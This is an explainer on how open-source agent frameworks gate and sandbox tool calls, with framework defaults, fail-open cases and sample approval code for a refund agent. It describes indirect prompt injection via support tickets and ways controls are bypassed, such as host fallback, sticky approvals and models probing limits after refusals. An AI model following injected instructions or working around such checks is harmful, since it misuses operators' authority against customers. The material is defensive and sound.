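# Approval gates and sandboxes in open-source AI agent frameworks, and what they can and cannot stop

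## How a model's output becomes an action, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model only produces text. To issue a refund, send an email or run a script, the software has to read that text, recognise a request in it and run the matching function. Developers usually take this software from an agent framework, an open-source package such as AutoGPT, Microsoft's AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, or OpenAI's Agents SDK.

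The framework sits between the model's text and the action, so a developer can stop an action there. Two protections, approval gates and sandboxes, get most of the attention. An approval gate pauses the run until a person, or code acting for one, approves or rejects the action. A sandbox limits which files, processes, network addresses and credentials executed code can reach. How much either one can prevent depends on what information it receives, which depends on where it sits in the chain from text to action.

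For example, a customer-support agent at an online shop might have five tools: it can read support tickets, look up orders, issue refunds, send email and run Python code. The shop's policy lets the agent refund up to $200, only to the card that originally paid, and email only the customer on the ticket. If a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, the agent should read the ticket, find the order, refund $60 and write back.

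### The agent loop

The framework first sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description of what it does, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the tool's arguments and their types. The refund tool might take an order number, an amount and a card.

The model may answer with a tool call, which is a structured request naming a function and its arguments. In the format described in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the arguments are structured text, and the call also carries an identifier that later links the result to the request. The call does not itself run the function. The same guide leaves execution to the developer's application, which can run the function or decline to.

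Next the framework parses the call, checks that the named tool exists, and usually checks that the arguments fit the schema. The framework's dispatch code then runs the named function. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, traced dispatch through the source code of two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Both look up the model's chosen name in a table of tools and call whatever they find there with the model's arguments. When LlamaIndex finds no such tool, it returns a "not found" result to the model and raises no security alarm.

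Last, the function's result goes back into the conversation. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes this step as a formula. If *H* is the conversation history, and calling tool *t* with argument *q* returns *o* = *t*(*q*), the new history is *H* · (tool, *o*), which is the old history with the output added at the end. In the plain loop, nothing checks *o* for safety before it is added. The model then reads the longer history and produces its next output. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the loop stops when the model gives a final answer with no more tool work to do. Handling one cracked kettle can therefore take four or five tool calls, and each result can influence the calls that follow.

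The trusted program that runs this loop, routes tool calls and records approvals is the harness. The model is not part of it.

### What the attacker controls

Anyone can open a support ticket, so the ticket-reading tool can work as its developer intended, on the shop's own database, and still return text that a stranger wrote. *Agenra* (2026), a paper on a policy language for agents, makes the same point about trusted retrieval tools in general. If the stranger's text contains instructions, such as a demand for a refund to a different card, the model receives them in the same input as the shop's instructions and may follow them. Placing hostile instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, is called indirect prompt injection.

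Security researchers have long called the resulting failure a confused deputy problem, in which an outsider induces a program to misuse its legitimate authority. Here, the ticket's author has no access to the shop's payment account and so acts through the agent, which does.

The threat model here follows Mellafe Zuvic's, in which the attacker controls content that the agent reads but cannot change the framework's code, the tools or the policy. It also assumes that injection sometimes works, so the question is what happens to the tool call that a misled model emits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, starts from a similar assumption, that models are unreliable rather than malicious. It holds that a system should treat a model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.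 One advantage of this approach is that the check does not depend on why a call is bad. Mellafe Zuvic notes that a check on the call treats an injected model and a secretly backdoored one alike. It would treat an honest mistake, such as entering $600 instead of $60, the same way.

Two of the threat model's assumptions hold only if the people deploying the agent take steps to make them true. The first is that the attacker cannot tamper with the tools. Zhao and colleagues also study a stronger attacker, who writes the descriptions of tools that an agent discovers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tool servers. An organization that connects its agent to tool servers run by strangers can no longer rely on this assumption.

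The second is that the attacker cannot change the code or the policy. If the Python tool runs model-written code on the same machine as the harness, with the same permissions, a successful injection could rewrite the refund limit or the dispatch code. To prevent this, OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes keeping the harness on trusted infrastructure, along with billing, audit logs and human review, and running model-directed code in a separate sandbox with narrow credentials. The sandbox then also protects the other controls from the agent.

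### Where a control can stand

Many developers would first write the shop's policy into the model's instructions. Instructions affect which calls the model makes, but they cannot stop a call. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites measurements from a proxy for MCP tools, which show that prompts do not reliably prevent unauthorized calls. With prompt instructions alone, the rate of unauthorized tool calls was 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt lowered it to between 4.0% and 37.0%, and removing the forbidden tools from the registry lowered it to zero. These figures are second-hand, and the zero is almost true by construction, since an agent can hardly call a tool that is not there.

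**The list of tools.** Capability gating means deciding in advance which tools an agent has. Because this happens before the agent makes any call, the decision can depend on which agent is running and for whom, but not on what the agent will ask for. An agent that only answers delivery questions should not have the refund tool. The shop's agent needs that tool, and once it has it, capability gating cannot limit how large a refund is or where it goes.

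The developer can also restrict which arguments the tool accepts. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, and gives the example of a refund function with no parameters, where code supplies the order number. The shop could do the same with the card. If the refund tool has no card argument and the code reads the card from the order record, no text in a ticket can redirect the money to another card.

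Per-call authorization decides whether a particular call is allowed, given its actual argument values. It is easily confused with schema validation. A schema that checks types and formats can reject a refund of "sixty" where the tool expects a number, but it would accept a refund of $5,000 or an attacker's card number, since both are in the expected format. An authorization rule can compare the amount with a $200 limit and the recipient with the address on the ticket.

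That comparison is useful only if the address comes from the shop's records. If the model supplies both the recipient and the "customer address" to check it against, one injection can corrupt both. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly.

The rule must also finish before the function starts. A gate is any check between a tool call and its execution that can stop the call, so a check that may finish after the tool has run does not qualify. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes a mode in which a check on the user's input runs alongside the agent, so tools may already have run by the time the check triggers. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes a hook in the framework that holds every tool call until a policy decision comes back. The hook still applies when an injection causes the model to request the call.

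Even a well-placed rule can check only the request. Surapani and colleagues describe an email that passes every type check while its body contains customer data from a different task. The shop's policy, as written, would let that email through if it went to the customer on the ticket. The rule also can't check what the tool does once it starts. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, points out that a malicious tool can pass a check on its parameters and then start other processes or reach resources outside its declared scope. The shop's Python tool poses a similar problem even if its developer meant no harm, because its one argument is a whole program.

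OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how an approval gate works in the Agents SDK. When a tool call needs approval, the SDK records an interruption instead of executing the call. The application collects the decision, and the same run resumes. A person can notice things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a stranger's home address in the body of an email, but sees only what the harness displays. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt that only asks "Allow this action?" reproduces the original problem. They want the request to show the operation, the arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the call.

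A sandbox limits the effects of an action. It receives information about files, processes and network connections, but not about tickets or customers. Surapani and colleagues observe that sandboxing may stop a command that wipes a disk but cannot determine whether the user's task authorizes an email.

The mismatch is even larger in the support agent, because the sandbox surrounds only the Python tool. The refund and email functions run in the harness with the shop's own credentials, so a wrongful refund never passes through the sandbox. The Python code can also bypass the rule on email recipients if it can reach a mail server and has a password for it, because it can then send email without calling the email tool. The relevant security principle is complete mediation, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines as ensuring that every way of performing an operation faces a security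 check.

**A filter on the result** runs after the function returns and before the model reads the output. The Agents SDK lets a developer attach a check that can replace a tool's output with a rejection message. The filter runs too late to undo an action such as a refund, but it is the only one of the five controls that can keep an injected instruction from reaching the model. Zhao and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on it for that, because tool results are often long and an attacker can spread an unsafe command over several steps so that no single result looks hostile. Their own filter searches results for sensitive data such as access keys, and they use checks on the tool call to stop hostile actions.

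The service that receives the request can also stop an action, outside the framework. For example, the shop's payment provider could refuse large refunds. Surapani and colleagues include such service-side checks among their six placements, but note that the service can often identify only the credential's owner, not the task behind the request.

They also describe a trade-off across all six. A control close to the model has more context about the task but less power to enforce anything, while a control close to the resource has more power but less context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the underlying difficulty a semantic gap, because people state a policy at one level and machines can enforce it at another. For example, the policy "only the customer on the ticket" refers to customers, but a sandbox works with network addresses.

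These controls can check whether a call is permitted, but none of them can check why the model made it. A $60 refund request prompted by a cracked kettle can be identical to one prompted by a planted instruction. *AgentKernel* weighs where the agent's input came from, which is useful evidence but doesn't establish what caused the model to make the call. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, because it produces the explanation from the same context that contains the planted text. An attacker who wants only what the policy already allows, such as an undeserved $150 refund to the card that paid for the order, may well get it.

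### What happens when a check breaks

A control can run into an error or a missing component, such as an argument in an unexpected form, an offline policy server, or an unavailable reviewer. When this happens, a fail-closed control refuses the action and a fail-open control lets it run. *KAIJU* (2026), another agent design, sends some decisions to an outside policy service and denies the call if the service does not answer. OpenAI recommends failing closed for security work when a review times out or the reviewer is unavailable.

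A control can fail open by accident, allowing an action it should block. In an early version of Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, a malformed amount could pass the spending ceiling. The amount was "not a number", a special value that programming languages use for undefined results. Checking whether this value is greater than the ceiling returns false, so a gate that refuses only amounts above the ceiling lets it through. The repaired version requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and it refuses the action if any error occurs.

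In most frameworks, a refusal goes back to the model like any other result. *KAIJU* warns that a model given the reason its call was blocked can rephrase the request, try another tool or probe the limits of the policy, so the paper's own design returns only a generic failure. Withholding the reason also hinders legitimate work, because a support agent told only that a refund failed cannot tell the customer that the amount was over the limit and that a person will have to review it.

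## Finding out what a framework does when nothing is configured

A framework can support both approval gates and sandboxes and still run every tool call unchecked when first installed, if both are off until a developer enables them. Feature lists tend not to distinguish controls that are on by default from those that are opt-in, so whoever sets up the shop's agent has to check the documentation and, where that is vague, the source code.

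### Tracing one action through the code

A reviewer should first record the exact version of every package involved, because defaults change between releases and online documentation usually describes the newest one. This may mean recording more than one version number. AutoGen, for example, keeps its agents in autogen-agentchat and its code executors in autogen-ext. A team that installs straight from a repository should record the commit.

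Whether AutoGen's code-running agent supports an approval gate depends on the version. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._code_executor_agent* shows that in an early build, a developer could give the agent only a name, an executor and a description. In Microsoft's source for version 0.5.1, the agent's configuration adds an optional list of sources but still has no field for approval. Later versions accept an approval function. Someone who runs the early build but reads the newer documentation would rely on a gate that their build does not have.

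With the version fixed, the reviewer picks one action and follows it from the point where the framework parses the model's output to the line that carries it out. In the early build this takes only a few lines. The agent uses a pattern match to extract every marked code block from the text messages it has received, passes the blocks to the executor and returns whatever they print. It checks only that a message is text and contains a code block, not who wrote it, so it would run a block that another agent had passed on from a web page in a text message.

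This route is not strictly a tool call, because the model never produces a structured request naming a function. A reviewer who searched only for function-calling code would miss it. It helps to also work backwards from the places where the program can start a process, write a file or contact another machine to whatever can trigger them.

For each check, the reviewer notes which values it examines, whether it can stop the action, and whether it is present by default. Many frameworks let a developer attach a hook, which is code that runs before each tool call, but some hooks can only observe the call and so are not gates. For example, a hook might write "refund requested" to a log but have no way to block the refund.

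Finally, the reviewer should check what happens when a component is missing. The documentation may describe only the normal case, so this means looking at how the code handles errors around each control. AutoGen's choice of executor is a good example.

### AutoGen and the missing Docker

AutoGen can run model-written code in Docker or directly on the host machine. Docker runs programs in containers, each with its own file system and view of running processes. Code run directly on the host has the permissions of the account that started the agent. AutoGen first made Docker the default in version 0.2.8, in January 2024, according to AG2's *Code execution is now by default inside docker container* (2024).

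In the later code, a helper function chooses the executor for developers who do not want to choose one themselves. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.code_executors*, the function looks for Docker's Python library, tries to contact the Docker service and, if the service responds, tries to create the Docker executor. If any step fails, the function issues a warning and returns the local executor instead.

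A Python warning normally prints a message and lets the program continue, so this control fails open, and code that the developer expected to run in a container runs on the host. The message includes advice to install Docker, but in an unattended service it may end up in a log that nobody reads. It can also mislead a reader, because it gives a missing or stopped Docker as the cause even when Docker was running and the executor failed for another reason.

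The framework makes this choice when the program creates the executor, so the same code can behave differently on two machines, or on one machine before and after a restart. A developer might test the shop's agent on a laptop that has Docker and then deploy it to a server that does not. On the server, model-written code would run on the same machine as the harness and its refund limit.

The same fallback appears in Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_ext.teams.magentic_one*, the code for a ready-made team of AutoGen agents that browses the web, reads files and runs programs. One example includes a comment that the Docker executor is the default, but this is true only where Docker works. Microsoft has deprecated leaving the executor unset and now asks developers to supply one. Supplying a Docker executor explicitly avoids the fallback.

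Magentic-One also accepts an approval function, which it passes to the agent that runs code. The function receives the code and returns a decision with a reason. If the developer supplies no function, the code runs without approval.

A separate setting, `hil_mode` ("human in the loop"), is easy to mistake for the approval function. It is off by default, and turning it on only adds a human participant to the agents' conversation. Microsoft's examples treat the two settings as independent, so a developer who turns on `hil_mode` alone still has no gate on the code. The approval function covers only code. The team's web-browsing agent never receives it, so submitting a form on a website would not trigger a request for approval.

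### AutoGPT's prompt and the ways around it

AutoGPT Classic, the 2023 program that let GPT-4 chain commands to pursue a goal, is the only project here whose approval gate is on by default. When run from the command line, it shows the user each proposed command and waits for permission. Packt's *What is continuous mode?* describes continuous mode as the setting that removes this step-by-step approval.

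In AutoGPT releases from 2023, a user could also answer the prompt with `y -5`, which authorized the next five commands before the agent had generated them. If the agent read a hostile web page during the second command, the page could influence the remaining three, and nobody would see their arguments before they ran. The current AutoGPT user guide does not mention this reply, so anyone who relies on the prompt should check whether the installed version accepts it.

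The `--continuous` option removes the prompt. AutoGPT's developers advise against using it and warn that the agent may run forever or do things the user would not normally authorize. `--continuous-limit` sets how many times the agent may run in this mode. The limit stops a runaway loop, but commands the agent runs before reaching it still go unchecked.

AutoGPT also restricts file access by default. The agent can read and write only inside its own workspace folder unless someone sets `RESTRICT_TO_WORKSPACE` to `False`. The developers recommend leaving the restriction on unless AutoGPT already runs inside a sandbox such as Docker or a virtual machine. As described, the restriction covers files but not network addresses or credentials. Two of the built-in commands run Python, and a reviewer should check separately whether a script started that way has to stay in the folder. An operator who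 does not need those commands can remove them with the `DISABLED_COMMANDS` setting, which is a form of capability gating.

The continuous-mode options belong to the `run` command. AutoGPT Classic can also run as a server with the `serve` command, whose listed options include none for authorization, so a reviewer cannot assume that the prompt exists there too.

According to the project's notice, AutoGPT Classic is a concluded experiment that is no longer supported, and the packages it depends on will not be updated. The notice directs users to the AutoGPT Platform, a separate product in which they build agents from connected blocks. Classic's prompt and settings don't show what the platform does when a block sends an email or runs code. Finding that out requires tracing those actions through the platform's own release.

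### Semantic Kernel and its filters

Semantic Kernel has no prompt of this kind. When a developer turns on automatic function invocation, the kernel runs the functions the model requests and sends the results back to the model. Unless the developer has added a filter, it does this without anyone's approval.

A filter is code that the developer writes and the kernel runs around an operation. Microsoft described three types in *Using Filters in Semantic Kernel* (2024) and announced their general release that November in *Announcing the GA Release of Filters for .NET and Python* (2024).

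- **The function invocation filter** runs every time the kernel invokes a function. It has access to the function and its arguments, can replace the result, and can retry after a failure.
- **The prompt render filter** runs when the kernel assembles a prompt for the model. It can remove personal data or keep the prompt from going out, but it is no place to check a refund.
- **The auto function invocation filter** runs only when the kernel is invoking functions automatically at the model's request. It also has access to the chat history, the full list of functions the model has asked for, and counters showing how far the loop has got.

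Each filter receives a piece of code called `next`, which runs the next filter or, if there are no more, the operation itself. If a filter does not call `next`, the operation never runs. A refund filter can therefore call `next` only if the amount is within a $200 limit. If the developer puts that check after the call to `next`, the refund is issued before the amount is checked.

This design makes it fairly easy to fail closed, because an error in the check before the filter calls `next` prevents the function from running. But the developer can undo that by catching the error and calling `next` anyway, perhaps to keep the agent working while a policy server is down. And if nobody registers the filter in the production configuration, nothing takes its place and the function runs.

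If the model requests three $150 refunds in one reply, the auto function invocation filter has access to all three together, whereas the ordinary function filter handles them one at a time. But the auto filter doesn't cover functions that the developer's own code invokes directly, so a check placed only there won't apply to those calls. After a filter blocks one function, the kernel moves on to the next one the model requested unless the filter also sets a termination flag.

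Before the redesign that Microsoft announced in April 2024, filters did not support operations that wait for an answer from elsewhere, such as a database lookup, and could not handle an error in the function itself. The redesign also renamed the interface from `IFunctionFilter` to `IFunctionInvocationFilter`, so a tutorial that uses the first name describes the more limited design.

### Tools that pause only when marked

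Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, lets the developer attach an approval requirement to the tool itself. According to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the developer wraps the function in an `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction` object in .NET, or sets the tool's `approval_mode` to `"always_require"` in Python.

In .NET, a function requires approval only if someone has wrapped it, so the default is to run without approval. The evidence for Python is slightly weaker because it comes from an example rather than a stated rule. The tutorial first defines an ordinary tool with no approval mode, then introduces the setting as the way to create a tool that needs approval. This strongly suggests that an unmarked tool runs straight away. The complete program at the end sets `approval_mode="never_require"` explicitly, with a comment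 recommending `"always_require"` in production. Setting the mode on every tool avoids relying on the default, and running one harmless unmarked tool shows what the installed version does.

Sample code can act as a default when developers copy it. Some of Microsoft's short Python examples set the user's answer to `True`, with a comment saying that a real application should ask someone. An application that kept that line would have an approval gate that approved every request without asking anyone.

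The OpenAI Agents SDK works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide states, "Tools declare when they need approval", and a developer marks a function tool by setting `needs_approval` to `True` or to a function that decides for each call. The guide does not state the default explicitly, but it treats approval throughout as something the developer adds. In the shop's agent, a refund tool registered without `needs_approval` would run as soon as the model called it.

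The SDK has no single approval setting that covers every kind of tool. Function tools and the tools that run local shell commands and apply patches to files use `needs_approval`. Connections to MCP servers use `require_approval` instead. The hosted shell, which runs commands in an environment that OpenAI provides, supports neither `needs_approval` nor the callback that approves or rejects shell commands in code, so a developer who switches from the local shell to the hosted one loses any approval gate they had turned on.

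Agents can also call other agents as tools. The developer can require approval for that call and, separately, for the tools inside the second agent. If the shop's agent hands refunds to a specialist agent, a person may approve the call to the specialist without ever seeing the refund, unless the specialist's refund tool also requires approval.

Both frameworks fail closed, so a call marked as needing approval does not run without a reviewer. The Agents SDK keeps an unresolved request in the list of pending approvals and pauses again. Microsoft's framework ends the run with a request for input and does not execute the function until the application sends back an approval. An application that never checks for such requests will appear to have stalled. Neither approval setting adds isolation, and the developer has to set up the Agents SDK's separate sandbox.

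### An audit of three other projects

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published a similar trace of three other open-source projects. LangChain and its companion LangGraph, which the audit treats as one project, are general toolkits for building agents. LlamaIndex began as a way to connect models to documents and now also runs agents. The Stripe Agent Toolkit lets an agent use the services of Stripe, a payment company.

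Mellafe Zuvic examined only whether each project runs a deterministic, fail-closed check on the actual argument values after the model emits a tool call and before the tool runs. A deterministic check always gives the same decision for the same inputs. The audit used the public source at fixed commits: 00ad96c for LangChain, bdb323e for LangGraph, 520aa4e for LlamaIndex (version 0.14.23), 0b4961f for the classic version of the Stripe toolkit, and f54c9e6 for its main version.

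By default, all three projects provide capability gating, but none authorizes argument values. LangChain's callbacks, which let a developer attach code to events during a run, cannot veto a call by returning a value. A developer can add a component that asks a person for approval, but has to connect it. In LlamaIndex, a person is involved only if a tool's author writes that step into the workflow.

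Of these cases, the Stripe toolkit puts the most money at stake. The developer can restrict the list of available actions and limit the Stripe key's permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on the values the model supplies, including the amount, currency and customer. If the shop's key permits refunds, the toolkit would pass on a $5,000 refund as readily as a $60 one. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

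To show that the gap was real, the author also ran a test through LangChain's normal dispatch, using a simulated merchant payment system. The test supplied a fixed model output containing a tool call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain executed it. A companion test on LlamaIndex gave the same result. Because the model output was fixed, these tests show how the frameworks handle a bad call but don't measure how often a model would produce one.

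One independent researcher, Mellafe Zuvic, carried out the audit and also proposes their own control to close the gap. Mellafe Zuvic does not claim a vulnerability or request an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known security flaws, and describes the findings as documented design choices that leave authorization to the developer. Single authorship matters less here than it would for an experiment with many judgment calls, because anyone can open the same commits and repeat the reading. The audit's age is a more practical limit, because a later release could add a check that these commits lack.

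The standard is also demanding. An approval gate alone would not meet it, because the person answering the prompt is not deterministic. The audit did not cover Semantic Kernel, Agent Framework or the Agents SDK, but judging by their documentation, they would not meet the standard without configuration either.

### Which projects are still developed

Microsoft put AutoGen into maintenance mode on October 2, 2025, according to Atlan, a data company that publishes guides to agent software. The last feature release, 0.7.5, came out two days earlier. AutoGen's front page on GitHub describes the project as community-managed, limits contributions to bug fixes, security patches and documentation, and directs new users to Agent Framework. Atlan points out that this notice is on GitHub but not on AutoGen's documentation site, so a developer who reads only the documentation could miss it.

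Microsoft told VentureBeat that Semantic Kernel is also in maintenance mode. It has promised to keep fixing critical bugs and security problems for at least a year after Agent Framework becomes generally available. *Microsoft Agent Framework* (Ayswarrya G, 2026) dates version 1.0 to April 3, 2026, so support could end as early as April 2027.

Because AutoGen is in maintenance mode, a future release is less likely to change its fallback to local execution, since a new default is a bigger change than a bug fix. Users who move to Agent Framework still have to verify its behavior. For example, a team that relied on a Semantic Kernel filter to cap refunds has to rebuild that check in the new framework and trace it again.

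### The defaults side by side

In the table, "none" means the developer has to supply the control. The entries for LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe describe the commits in the June 2026 audit.

| Framework | Approval by default | Isolation by default | How to switch them on | If something fails or is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT Classic (command line) | Prompt before each command | Agent's file access limited to the workspace folder | Both are already on; `--continuous` removes the prompt | Waits if nobody answers the prompt |
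| AutoGPT Platform | Check the installed release | Check the installed release | Check the installed release | Check the installed release |
| AutoGen (Magentic-One) | None | Docker, if it works | Supply an approval function; supply a Docker executor | Without Docker, prints a warning and runs code on the host |
| Semantic Kernel (automatic invocation) | None | None | Register a filter; add isolation separately | An error before `next` blocks the function; with no filter, the function runs |
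| Microsoft Agent Framework | None for unmarked tools (in Python, inferred from Microsoft's examples) | None for function tools | `approval_mode="always_require"` in Python or `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction` in .NET; add isolation separately | A marked call does not run until someone approves it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | None for unmarked function tools | None for function tools | `needs_approval`; set up a sandbox separately | A marked call stays paused until someone decides |
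| LangChain / LangGraph | None | None for tool functions | Connect the human-approval component; add isolation separately | A callback's return value cannot stop the call |
| LlamaIndex | None | None for tool functions | Write an approval step into the tool's workflow; add isolation separately | An unknown tool name produces a "not found" result for the model |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | None | None; the Stripe key's permissions limit which operations are possible | Add a gate in front of the toolkit; narrow the key's permissions | The toolkit has no check on amounts that could fail |

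## Setting up an approval that pauses the run

The OpenAI Agents SDK pauses the run when the model calls a tool marked as needing approval. The application can then save the run, ask someone for a decision, and continue minutes or days later. The Python version added this feature in release 0.8.0, according to *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, NewReleases' copy of the release notes. Projects on older versions have to upgrade to that release or a later one, and the version list from OpenAI (2026) dates it to February 5, 2026.

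### Marking the refund tool

Setting `needs_approval=True` would send every refund to a reviewer. This version of the shop's tool uses a function instead, and asks for approval of any refund above $50:

```python
from typing import Annotated
from agents import function_tool
from pydantic import Field

async def refund_needs_review(ctx, params, call_id) -> bool:
    amount = params.get("amount_cents")
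    small = isinstance(amount, int) and 0 < amount <= 5_000
    return not small

@function_tool(needs_approval=refund_needs_review)
async def issue_refund(
    order_id: str,
    amount_cents: Annotated[int, Field(gt=0, le=20_000)],
) -> str:
    return await refund_original_card(order_id, amount_cents)
```

`refund_original_card` stands for the shop's own payment code, which reads the card from the order record. The SDK passes the approval function the run's context, the parsed arguments and the call's identifier. The run pauses for the $60 kettle refund but not for a $20 one.

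The function skips approval only when the amount is a whole number of cents up to $50, so a missing or malformed amount triggers a prompt. If it instead required approval only for amounts above $50, a malformed value might go through without approval, as "not a number" did in the early version of ScopeGate.

An approval function can only decide whether to ask for approval, so the $200 limit must be enforced elsewhere. OpenAI's *Tools* describes adding a minimum and maximum to a numeric argument, which the SDK enforces when it validates the call. With the limit in the schema, a tired reviewer can't approve a $5,000 refund. But a fixed maximum doesn't account for the kettle's $60 price, so the payment code still has to compare the amount with the order.

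The $50 threshold also applies to each call separately, so four $50 refunds would all go through without a prompt. The application could keep a running total in the run's context and have the approval function check that too. Requiring approval for every refund also avoids the problem, but it means more prompts.

### From the pause to the refund

The rest of the flow is a loop in the application:

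```python
from agents import Agent, Runner

agent = Agent(name="Support agent", tools=[issue_refund])
result = await Runner.run(agent, request)

while result.interruptions:
    state = result.to_state()
    for call in result.interruptions:
        if await ask_reviewer(call.name, call.arguments):
            state.approve(call)
        else:
            state.reject(call)
    result = await Runner.run(agent, state)
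```

When the model requests the $60 refund, the SDK's runner evaluates the approval rule. If the call needs approval, the runner checks for a stored decision. None exists yet, so the runner adds the call to `interruptions` without executing it. Each entry includes the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments.

The JavaScript version of OpenAI's SDK pauses the run at the end of the model's turn and returns all pending approvals together. So if the model requests a refund and an email in the same turn, and only the refund tool needs approval, the email may already have been sent when the reviewer sees the refund.

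The application then turns the result into a `RunState`, records the decision and passes the state back to the runner with the original top-level agent. This time the runner finds the stored approval and issues the refund. Resuming from the state continues the same run. If the application started again from the customer's message, the model would produce a new call, perhaps with a different amount.

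The code uses `while` because the resumed run may need further approvals. OpenAI's shortest example uses `if`, which handles only one round of approvals. It also approves every call without asking anyone, as do some of Microsoft's samples.

### Six design choices

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins. It reports runtime approval in 15 of the 21 production systems and sorts the designs along six dimensions. The survey relies on public documentation for the production systems, so it may miss internal controls. It is also better evidence of which controls vendors ship than of whether they work. Still, the dimensions make a useful checklist, and the last column of the table below applies them to the shop.

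| Dimension | Options found by Wang and colleagues | A choice for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Object: what the reviewer approves | A call, a batch, a plan, a file change or a wider permission | One refund |
| Granularity: how much one decision covers | A command, a tool call, a plan, a session, or an amount that varies with risk | One call |
| Trigger: when the run pauses | Every action, leaving a sandbox, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, a user's rule, or low confidence on the agent's part | Every refund, or those above $50 |
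| Response options | Allow or deny, remember the answer, edit the call, choose a tier, or add feedback | Approve once, or reject with an optional message |
| Fatigue mitigation: how to prompt less often | Remembered approvals, automatic approval in a sandbox, risk screening, plan or session approval, or no prompts at all | No prompt for small refunds |
| Information shown | A bare question, the raw call, a risk explanation, a diff, a plan, or a summary that expands | Amount, order total, card and ticket text |

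Some of these options are easier for an attacker to bypass than others. For example, a trigger based on the agent's confidence is a poor defense against prompt injection, because a misled model can be entirely confident.

An approval prompt should give the reviewer more information than most do. Wang and colleagues found that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, and that richer displays such as diffs are mostly limited to file changes. The raw refund call contains only an order number and `6000`, so a reviewer can't tell whether the kettle cost $60 or whether the order has already had a refund. The application should add those facts from the shop's records.

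### How much one approval should cover

By default, an approval in the SDK covers one call. If the application passes `always_approve=True`, it becomes a sticky approval, which covers every later call to the same tool for the rest of the run. The runner accepts a stored decision without prompting, so a sticky approval also overrides the $50 rule. After a reviewer approves the kettle refund this way, the agent could refund $200 on another order in the same run without anyone seeing it.

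How bad this is depends on how the shop divides its work into runs. If each ticket gets its own run, the approval ends with that ticket. If one run handles the day's queue, an approval given for an honest customer's kettle also covers the stranger whose ticket contains hostile instructions. Saving and reloading the run doesn't clear the approval, because OpenAI stores sticky decisions in the saved state.

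People stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, which is the argument for sticky approvals. Repeatedly approving a harmless order lookup protects nobody, but a tool that harmless probably doesn't need approval in the first place. For refunds, I expect few shops to see enough prompts in a single run to justify the risk of a sticky approval.

Wang and colleagues call "always allow" the most common way to reduce prompts in production and the worst for long-term security, since each use widens what the agent can do without review. A sticky rejection, set with `always_reject=True`, is much safer because at worst it blocks legitimate refunds until the run ends. It is useful when a reviewer spots an injected request and expects the model to try again.

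There are other ways to prompt less often. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. This wouldn't help with refunds, which happen outside the sandbox. They also describe RTBAS, a research design that prompts only for risky actions. In published tests, it prevented every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 production systems had adopted it.

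A reviewer could also approve a plan, such as "look up the order, refund the kettle, email the customer". The reviewer then makes one decision instead of several, and a plan is easier to follow than a series of raw calls. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later for a separate review of the finished code. But the reviewer approves the plan before the agent has filled in the details. If the agent then reads a hostile ticket, it can refund a different order. The SDK's flow works on individual calls, so the shop would have to build plan approval itself, and it should keep the approval on the refund call as well.

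### Who decides, and what the model receives

Some tools accept a callback, a function that approves or rejects a call without pausing the run. OpenAI supports this for the local shell and patch tools through `on_approval`, and for hosted MCP servers through `on_approval_request`. Calls to plain function tools, including the refund tool, always pause the run when they need approval. The application's code can still resolve the pending call without asking a person, for instance by rejecting a refund on an order that has already had one.

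An approval check in code runs immediately, at any hour, and applies the same test to every call. A person is slower but can notice that a ticket reads strangely. The shop can use both, with code rejecting clear violations and a person deciding the rest. Its log should record whether code or a person approved each refund, because `state.approve` works the same way in either case.

After a rejection, the model receives a standard refusal message unless the developer changes the text. OpenAI's later Python guide describes a formatter that sets the default for the whole run and a `rejection_message` that overrides it for a single call. An earlier edition of the guide doesn't mention `rejection_message`, so a team on an older release should check that its version supports it.

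A specific message helps when the model has made a mistake. If it requested $600 for the kettle, a reviewer can reply that the order total was $60, and the model can correct the call. If the reviewer suspects an injection, the standard text is better because it reveals less. Either way, the run continues after the rejection, and the model may try another tool. To stop the agent, the application must leave the run paused and pass the ticket to a person.

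### Binding the approval to the arguments

An approval protects the shop only if the call that runs is the one the reviewer read. If the application recorded only that someone had approved "a refund for this ticket", the model could later change the order or the amount and still use the approval. The SDK avoids this by tying a one-off approval to the call's identifier. A refund for a different amount is a new call with a new identifier, so it needs its own approval.

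The application can still break that link by showing the reviewer a summary written by the model, which might mention $60 while the arguments contain 20,000 cents. The approval prompt should display the arguments from the pending call. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI similarly advises giving the reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it.

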